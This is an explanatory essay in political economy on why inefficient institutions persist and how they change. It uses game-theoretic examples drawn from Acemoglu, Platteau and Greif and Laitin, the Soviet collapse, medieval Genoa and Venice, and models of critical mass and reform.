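A reform may benefit the people who introduce it but eventually lead to an outcome they would hate. Suppose a ruler can keep absolute power or grant a limited reform, such as an elected parliament with a few powers. The table shows invented payoffs per period.

| | Ruler | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | 5 | 2 |
| Limited reform | 7 | 4 |
| Full democracy | 1 | 6 |

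Both sides prefer the limited reform to absolute rule. But the citizens would like to go further, and once they have a parliament they are strong enough to do so in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, granting the reform is worth

7 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 16

to the ruler, or 1.6 per period on average. Keeping absolute power is worth 5 per period, so the ruler refuses.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study such "slippery slopes". In their analysis, an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives people would prefer are themselves unstable. The limited reform would make everyone better off than absolute rule does if it lasted.

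This argument doesn't require uncertainty. The ruler refuses the reform because he or she knows exactly what will happen. A ruler with a discount factor below one third would grant the reform, enjoy the 7 and care little about what came next. Patience helped traders cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it preserves an inefficient institution. The ruler would accept the reform if it were certain to last at least 11 periods, but the citizens cannot commit to waiting.

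A ruler may refuse a limited reform because the citizens might go further. Suppose that in each period after the first, there is a chance h that the reform will give way to full democracy. Granting the reform is then worth (7 + 9h)/(0.1 + 0.9h) to the ruler, compared with 50 for keeping absolute power. The reform is worth granting only if h is at most 1/18, or about 5.6% per period. The ruler will therefore grant it if they estimate the risk at 3%, but not at 10%.

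The same concern applies to economic policies that don't look like constitutional changes. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economics versus Politics* (2013) that removing a market failure can change who holds political power, and so make later policies worse. For example, a trade union may raise its members' wages at the expense of other workers, but unions have also helped create and defend democracies. Weakening them may make the economy more efficient but later leave the government with fewer checks on its power.

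The way a government introduces a reform may also affect the country's institutions. Przeworski thought that Poland's leaders damaged its new democracy by pushing complicated laws through parliament without consultation. Two years after the transition, the institutions that Poles trusted most were the army, the church and the police. Rodrik doubted Przeworski's conclusion and thought that speed had been essential. If Przeworski was right, a government that acts before voters can object avoids their doubts about who will gain, but weakens institutions that the country will need afterwards.

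### The Soviet Union and Russia

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985, faced a problem like the ruler's. He wanted to make the one-party system work better. In 1989 he allowed contested elections to a new Congress of People's Deputies, which in March 1990 removed the Communist Party's guaranteed leading role from the constitution. In August 1991 senior officials attempted a coup to stop a treaty that would have given more power to the country's republics, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

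The danger of a slippery slope helps explain why party officials resisted even modest reforms, but not why Gorbachev went ahead. Presumably he thought the risk was much lower than it was. If Kuran is right that many opponents of the regime had hidden their views, the risk would have been hard to judge from inside the Kremlin. In that case, uncertainty made reform possible, since a leader with the same aims who had foreseen the collapse would have refused it. Rulers elsewhere who watched the collapse had reason to raise their estimates of h.

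The leaders who came next had to design new institutions without knowing how they would work. In *Institutional Design, Uncertainty, and Path Dependency during Transitions*, McFaul uses three cases from the Soviet and Russian transition to study why some designs last and others don't, focusing on uncertainty and path dependency (the way earlier choices limit later ones).

Russia's presidency shows that the creators of an institution can fail to foresee its major effects. In the spring of 1991, after a referendum, Russia's Congress of People's Deputies approved the creation of an elected president. Boris Yeltsin won the office that June. In September 1993, after a long struggle over economic policy and the division of powers, he ordered the Congress to dissolve. When deputies refused to leave their building, he sent in the army. A new constitution that December abolished the Congress and gave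 the president wider powers.

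## Other reasons inefficient institutions last, and how they end

Inefficient institutions can last even when everyone knows what would replace them and who would gain. Economists have several explanations for this, and each points to a different remedy.

### Whether a better arrangement is feasible

An institution that looks wasteful may still be efficient if nothing better is feasible. The four approaches to institutions that Platteau surveys differ over how common real inefficiency is. In the transaction-cost approach, people choose whatever arrangement minimises the cost of making and enforcing deals. Inefficient arrangements should then disappear, since those who would gain from a better one can pay the rest to accept it. Platteau objects that this works only if people can bargain at no cost, make whatever payments are necessary and enforce what they agree.

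The principal-agent approach treats an institution as a contract that one party designs to motivate another, whose conduct is hard to observe. Such contracts are the best available given what people can observe. In Platteau's own research on fishing in Senegal, for example, a boat owner waiting on the beach can't tell how much fish the crew sold at sea or how much fuel it burned. In 80% of the fishing units Platteau studied, the captain was the owner or a close relative. Owners had reason to fear being cheated, though an outsider might think they were passing over better captains. When the government helped university graduates start fishing businesses in the late 1980s, their captains cheated them so thoroughly that the scheme failed. The few graduates who stayed in the trade sold their boats and moved into transport and marketing.

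The equilibrium approach can explain inefficient institutions because a game can have both a good and a bad equilibrium. Bad arrangements can also survive in the evolutionary approach, even though people copy what works. Platteau points out that selection can work only on arrangements that somebody has tried, and that a group may prevail because it has a stronger army, not better institutions. It can also be hard to show that a surviving institution is inefficient, because nobody has seen the alternative in operation.

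### Better arrangements that people fail to adopt

The simplest explanation is coordination failure. Everyone may know that one system of measurement is easier to use than another, but a merchant who switches alone will confuse customers. Fear can also keep an inefficient institution in place. Platteau cites work by George Akerlof and Timur Kuran on rules such as those of caste, under which people shun anyone who breaks the rules or deals with a rule-breaker. Each person then helps enforce a system they may hate, without a ruler having to impose it.

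Commitment problems arise when some people would lose from a change and don't trust the winners to compensate them. Suppose an estate earns 20 a year, of which the landlord gets 12 and the tenants get 8. A reform that gave the tenants the land would raise its yearly income to 30. If they then paid the landlord 15 a year, both sides would be better off. But once the tenants own the land, they do better to pay nothing and keep all 30. If they pay in advance instead, the landlord can take the money and block the reform. Repeated dealings helped the traders in earlier examples trust each other, but here the reform takes away the landlord's means of punishing a broken promise.

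Daron Acemoglu made this argument about politics in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient outcome. But nobody can hold whoever controls the courts to a contract the way a court can hold a firm to one. Slippery slopes are a related problem, because citizens can't commit to stopping at a limited reform.

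Power is another common explanation, but by itself it explains only how the proceeds are divided, not why they are smaller than they could be. A ruler who can take what he likes should prefer the most productive arrangement and take a large part of what it produces. Power preserves an inefficient institution when the ruler could not secure that share after a change, often because he would also lose his power. The institution may also give its beneficiaries the means to defend it.

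Small groups with a lot at stake are also easier to organise. In one of Platteau's examples, leading a campaign costs 30. If two people would each gain 20 from its success, neither will lead it alone, although together they would gain 40. If one would gain 45 and the other 15, the first will lead it without help. Platteau uses this to explain why farm policy tends to favour producers over the much larger number of consumers.

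*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) describes how a public pension can gain supporters while its benefits shrink. Pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children to support them in old age. Suppose 70 workers each pay 10 a year to support 30 pensioners, who get about 23 each. Later there are 45 workers and 55 pensioners, who get about 8 each. The pension is worth about a third as much, but pensioners are now a majority of voters.

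Finally, institutions can support one another, which economists call complementarity. Suppose weak courts and customary land tenure together are worth 3 to each person, and good courts and written titles together would be worth 5. Written titles are worth only 1 while the courts are weak, because cheats can forge them. Good courts are worth only 2 without titles, because they cost money and have few documents to use as evidence. Changing either institution alone therefore makes people worse off. Greif and Laitin cite a French case described by the political scientist Jonah Levy. As the state took charge of the economy, local business associations declined. When the left tried to make localities responsible for economic development in the 1980s, it found no organised businesses there to work with.

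### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that the institution will last, so its survival can't show which is right. They differ in what they predict would end the deadlock.

| Explanation | What should help | What should not help on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the successor institution | A local trial, or a neighbour's experience | A promise of compensation from the winners |
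| Coordination failure | A public date for everyone to switch | Compensation, since nobody would lose |
| Commitment problem | An outsider who guarantees the payments | Better information about the gains |
| Self-reproducing power | A fall in the beneficiaries' income or support | A public date for everyone to switch |
| Complementary institutions | Changing them together | Changing one of them |

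A reformer could compare districts that received different kinds of help. If resistance to a land reform fell wherever a bank guaranteed the landlords' compensation, but not where officials only explained the benefits, that would point to a commitment problem. If the problem were instead the uncertainty Fernandez and Rodrik describe, resistance should fall with the explanation but not with the guarantee, at least if the explanation showed some voters that they would gain.

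Historical cases are harder because several explanations may apply at once. In Spain between 1500 and 1700, the shepherds' guild, the Mesta, kept its right to drive flocks across the country, although arable land was becoming scarce and farmers wanted exclusive rights to it. The Crown protected the guild because it relied on wool export taxes. Platteau treats this as a case of bargaining power. But if exclusive rights would have made the land more productive, the farmers could in principle have offered the Crown more than the wool tax brought in. The Crown might have doubted that they would keep paying (a commitment problem), had no idea how much a new tax would raise (uncertainty), or had no officials able to collect it (a missing complementary institution). Records of what the farmers offered, and of why the Crown's advisers turned it down, would be better evidence than the guild's long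 survival.

### Can an equilibrium explain its own end?

The political scientists Peter Hall and Rosemary Taylor raised a more basic objection in 1996. If an institution is an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to depart from it, so any change must apparently come from outside. The situation before the institution was presumably an equilibrium too, so it is hard to see how the institution began. Greif and Laitin accept that this criticism is fundamentally fair.

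An equilibrium depends on conditions such as the players' patience, their wealth and the outside threats they face. Game theorists call these conditions parameters and usually treat them as fixed. But Greif and Laitin argue that an institution can slowly change some of them, because it affects people's wealth, loyalties, skills and choice of where to live. They call such conditions quasi-parameters. An analyst can treat them as fixed when asking whether the institution will hold this year, but not whether it will hold in a century.

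A small shift in a quasi-parameter usually doesn't change how people behave. They may not notice it, and those who do still expect others to follow the old rule and have no agreed alternative. But the shift changes how much disturbance the institution can survive. An institution is self-reinforcing if its effects widen the range of conditions under which it holds, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

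Greif and Laitin illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each partner gets b in a round when both cooperate and b + e for cheating a partner who cooperates, and both get nothing if both cheat. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, cooperation is a best response when

b/(1 − δ) ≥ b + e, that is, when δ ≥ e/(b + e).

Suppose e is 1, b starts at 2 and the discount factor is 0.4. Cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3, so it holds. But suppose each round of cooperation lowers b by 0.1, as it might if two crews worked together so well that they depleted their fishing ground. After five rounds b is 1.5 and the required discount factor is exactly 0.4, so cooperation still holds. After the sixth round the requirement rises to about 0.42 and cooperation ends, with no earlier change in conduct for an observer to see.

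If each round instead raises b by 0.1, b reaches 3 after ten rounds and the required discount factor falls to 0.25. Suppose the temptation e then rises from 1 to 1.4. At the start, this would have ended cooperation, because the required discount factor would have been 0.41. After ten rounds it is only 0.32, so cooperation survives.

The decline is gradual only if the partners don't foresee it. If they knew that b would keep falling, they would know that cooperation must eventually stop, and it would unravel at once, as it does between traders who know which round is their last. Greif and Laitin therefore assume that people often treat present conditions as permanent. This is plausible for changes that take generations, but less so for changes in a fishing ground that two crews visit every day.

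### Venice and Genoa

Greif and Laitin apply the theory to two Italian trading cities in which powerful clans had agreed to cooperate. In Genoa, the clans set up a commune around 1096 and chose consuls to govern it. Each clan would have seized control if its rival had not been strong enough to deter it. Cooperation made the city richer, which gave each clan more to gain from seizing control. The clans fortified their neighbourhoods, gathered clients and taught their members to avenge insults to the clan.

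From 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, tried to regain control of northern Italy. This threat made civil war especially dangerous for Genoa, so its clans kept the peace and the city's trade expanded. In 1164 wars in Germany drew the emperor away. The outside threat was now as low as it had been before 1154, but this time Genoa fell into a long civil war.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose two clans share control of the city equally in peacetime, and full control is worth W. A clan that is temporarily stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war but would lose C by fighting. Attacking is worth 0.6W − C and peace is worth 0.5W, so the clan does better by attacking if 0.1W is greater than C.

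| | Value of the city (W) | Cost of war (C) | Gain from attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1154 | 40 | 5 | −1 | Peace |
| Under threat, by 1164 | 80 | 15 | −7 | Peace |
| After the threat recedes | 80 | 5 | 3 | War |

In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a new arrangement. They hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers. He had good reason to oppose any clan that tried to seize the city, because he was paid at the end of his term and a victorious clan would have had no reason to pay him. This kept the peace for a time, but the clans went on arming. Families formed larger alliances under a shared surname, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. Commoners also grew rich enough from trade to form their own faction. Eventually the podestà could no longer keep the factions in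 balance, and the system collapsed.

Venice's clans had also fought one another over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. During the eleventh and twelfth centuries they limited the Doge's powers and made the office very hard to capture. To choose a Doge, the Venetians drew thirty members of the Great Council by lot, then went through nine more rounds of lots and nominations. No family could have more than one member on any committee. There were many other offices, with short terms, so many clans had a turn. Each clan also expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over.

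Under these rules, greater wealth made the city safer. Suppose that ten clans each get a tenth of W, and that a clan attacking the other nine has a one-in-twenty chance of winning. Attacking is worth 0.05W − C and peace is worth 0.1W, so the advantage of peace grows with W. A clan also had little to gain from building towers or recruiting clients. Greif and Laitin conclude that trade undermined Genoa's institutions and reinforced those of Venice.

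An outside event still set off the civil war in Genoa. The theory explains why the absence of an imperial threat, harmless before 1154, was so dangerous ten years later. But the comparison has the same weaknesses as the one between the Maghribis and Genoa, since it involves only two societies and the theory was developed after the history was known. Greif and Laitin suggest a further test but did not carry it out. If Venice's institutions weakened loyalty to the clan, marriages between clans should have become more common there than in Genoa.

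A harder test is their 2004 forecast about two modern countries. In Estonia, they expected young Russian speakers to learn Estonian and join the majority, so that the political division between the two groups would fade. In Nigeria, they expected tribal divisions to last, because groups that could show they were distinct could claim their own state within the federation and a share of the oil revenue.

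### Critics of the answer

Kathleen Thelen, a historical institutionalist, argued that scholars can't explain how an institution changes unless they know what keeps it going. She compared the dominant parties of Sweden and Italy after the Second World War. The Swedish party had won support through successful policies, and it recovered after losing an election. The Italian party had relied on patronage, and it collapsed after its defeat. Greif and Laitin agree, and offer their theory as a way to identify what sustains an institution.

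Greif and Laitin disagree more with the political scientist Paul Pierson, who explained persistence by increasing returns, meaning that an arrangement becomes harder to leave the longer people live with it. They reply that Pierson doesn't specify which conditions are changing, and that growing benefits and growing support are different things. Their pension example backs up this distinction, since support rises as the benefit falls.

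Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, accuse rational-choice theories of "endogeneity blindness". Their main target is Guala's account of institutions as rules in equilibrium. They argue that Guala's account explains why a type of institution, such as money, exists at all, and that to do this it assumes identical players, no earlier institutions and rules that everyone understands and obeys. These assumptions leave out most of what causes institutions to change from within. Aydinonat and Ylikoski call the idea of a quasi-parameter ingenious but regard it as a placeholder, because no one can use the theory to predict which conditions will shift. They think Greif and Laitin's histories would explain nearly as much without the formal models.

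This is partly right. The theory doesn't imply that Genoa's trade would grow or that the emperor would leave. But a condition such as 0.1W > C gives a historian reason to look at the city's wealth and the cost of fighting. It also shows how prosperity could endanger the peace, whereas a narrative might easily treat prosperity as a reason for peace to last.

Aydinonat and Ylikoski recommend models in which people differ in power and argue over what the rules mean. One of their examples is Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier's work on the European Union. The member states write the treaties, but the treaties leave gaps, and the Parliament, the Council and the Commission bargain over how to fill them. The resulting informal practices influence what the governments write in the next treaty, so the rules can keep changing without any outside shock.

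An equilibrium theorist can accept this, because a rule with gaps never settled what people should expect in the situations it left out. *Ideas, institutions, and incompleteness* (Hingl and Shera, 2025) develops this point within the rules-in-equilibrium account. In a baseball game in 1893, a fielder deliberately failed to make an easy play in order to gain a bigger advantage. No rule forbade this, but the umpire called the batting side's player out because the trick went against the spirit of the game. A new rule soon made the decision official. Hingl and Shera argue that an institution influences how it changes, because its rules determine which situations they leave open. In those situations, a shared idea such as sportsmanship can give people a new focal point, and coordination may break down without one. Their theory doesn't predict which idea will prevail, so it too leaves much of the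 explanation to history.

### What ends a bad equilibrium

People can change an institution before it undermines itself. A public signal may be enough if nobody wants to keep the old rule once the others have switched, as when Sweden changed to driving on the right. When people are afraid to switch, a few who are willing to go first can bring about the change.

Platteau reproduces an example from Kuran in which ten people dislike a regime. Each will oppose it openly once a certain percentage of the group does so.

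| Person | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

Person a protests alone, so only 10% of the group is protesting and nobody else joins. If b's threshold falls from 20 to 10, b joins a, which brings in c, then d, and so on until 90% of the group is protesting. A second person who would protest whatever the others did would have the same effect. Who has the courage to protest early matters more than how courageous the group is overall. Even if d, e, f, g and h all had thresholds of 20, a would still protest alone, because nobody else would join with only 10% protesting. Platteau notes that the same process can lead to something far worse than the status quo, since people may also join in mass killing once enough others take part.

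Starting an institution can require a critical mass for a different reason. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group with a shared resource. Contributors pay 1 into a common pool. Monitors also pay 1, and they receive a share of the pool for checking on others and punishing free riders. Everyone tends to copy whoever is doing better. With the model's main figures, a free rider expects to lose 5m in punishment, where m is the share of monitors in the group. Contributing is therefore better than free riding only if 5m > 1, which takes at least five monitors in a group of 20. With fewer, contributing is no better than free riding, and without contributions there is nothing to pay the monitors. The group can therefore remain without an institution that would last once started.

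Anagnou and colleagues then let people misjudge the punishment. If everyone overestimates it by half, contributing seems worthwhile with only three monitors, while if everyone underestimates it by a quarter, it takes six. A mistaken belief that enforcement already exists can help create it. The institution also started more easily when people's errors varied but had no overall bias. Anagnou and colleagues explain that when punishment is rare, the true figure is already close to zero, so underestimates can hardly lower it, while overestimates can raise it a lot.

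Proportional errors with "no overall bias" can still raise the average estimate, though. If one person thinks the punishment is four times its true size and another thinks it is a quarter of its true size, their average estimate is more than twice the true figure. When the researchers instead added or subtracted errors of a fixed size, the group became more likely to switch in either direction, so an institution could also collapse by accident. Every version with proportional errors still required a critical mass.

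A reformer can also change the game so that the old equilibrium no longer exists. Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, assume "status-quo inertia", meaning that people stay in the old equilibrium if it is still a Nash equilibrium after a reform. They compare reforms that change payoffs, add an option, remove one, or replace one with another. In their main example, two players choose between an old technology and a new one.

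| | B keeps the old | B adopts the new |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the old** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A adopts the new** | 1, 0 | 5, 5 |

If both players start with the old technology, a player who switches alone gets 1 instead of 3, so a subsidy for the new technology has no effect unless it is greater than 2. Adding a third option doesn't help if keeping the old technology is still a best response. Removing the old technology ends the old equilibrium. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues think replacing it often works even better, because people then know what to adopt instead.

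The prediction that people stay put after a weak reform follows directly from the assumption, so it isn't evidence of how people behave. The assumption also ignores changes in players' confidence that others will switch. Without a subsidy, a player in this game should switch if the other is at least 2/7 (about 29%) likely to switch. A subsidy of 1 halves that threshold to 1/7, which could be enough to move hesitant players, although the model implies that the subsidy would achieve nothing. Inertia can also help a reformer. A subsidy of 2.5 would make both players switch, and the government could then withdraw it, because adopting the new technology would be the status quo and an equilibrium even without the subsidy.

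*Changing the Game* gives examples of removed options, but only some of those options become impossible to take. After Israel destroyed Egypt's aircraft on the ground in 1967, Egypt could no longer mount an effective air campaign, whatever anyone expected. But when a regulator bans a risky financial contract, banks can still sign it. Like any other formal rule backed by penalties, the ban ends the old equilibrium only if banks expect judges and officials to enforce it.
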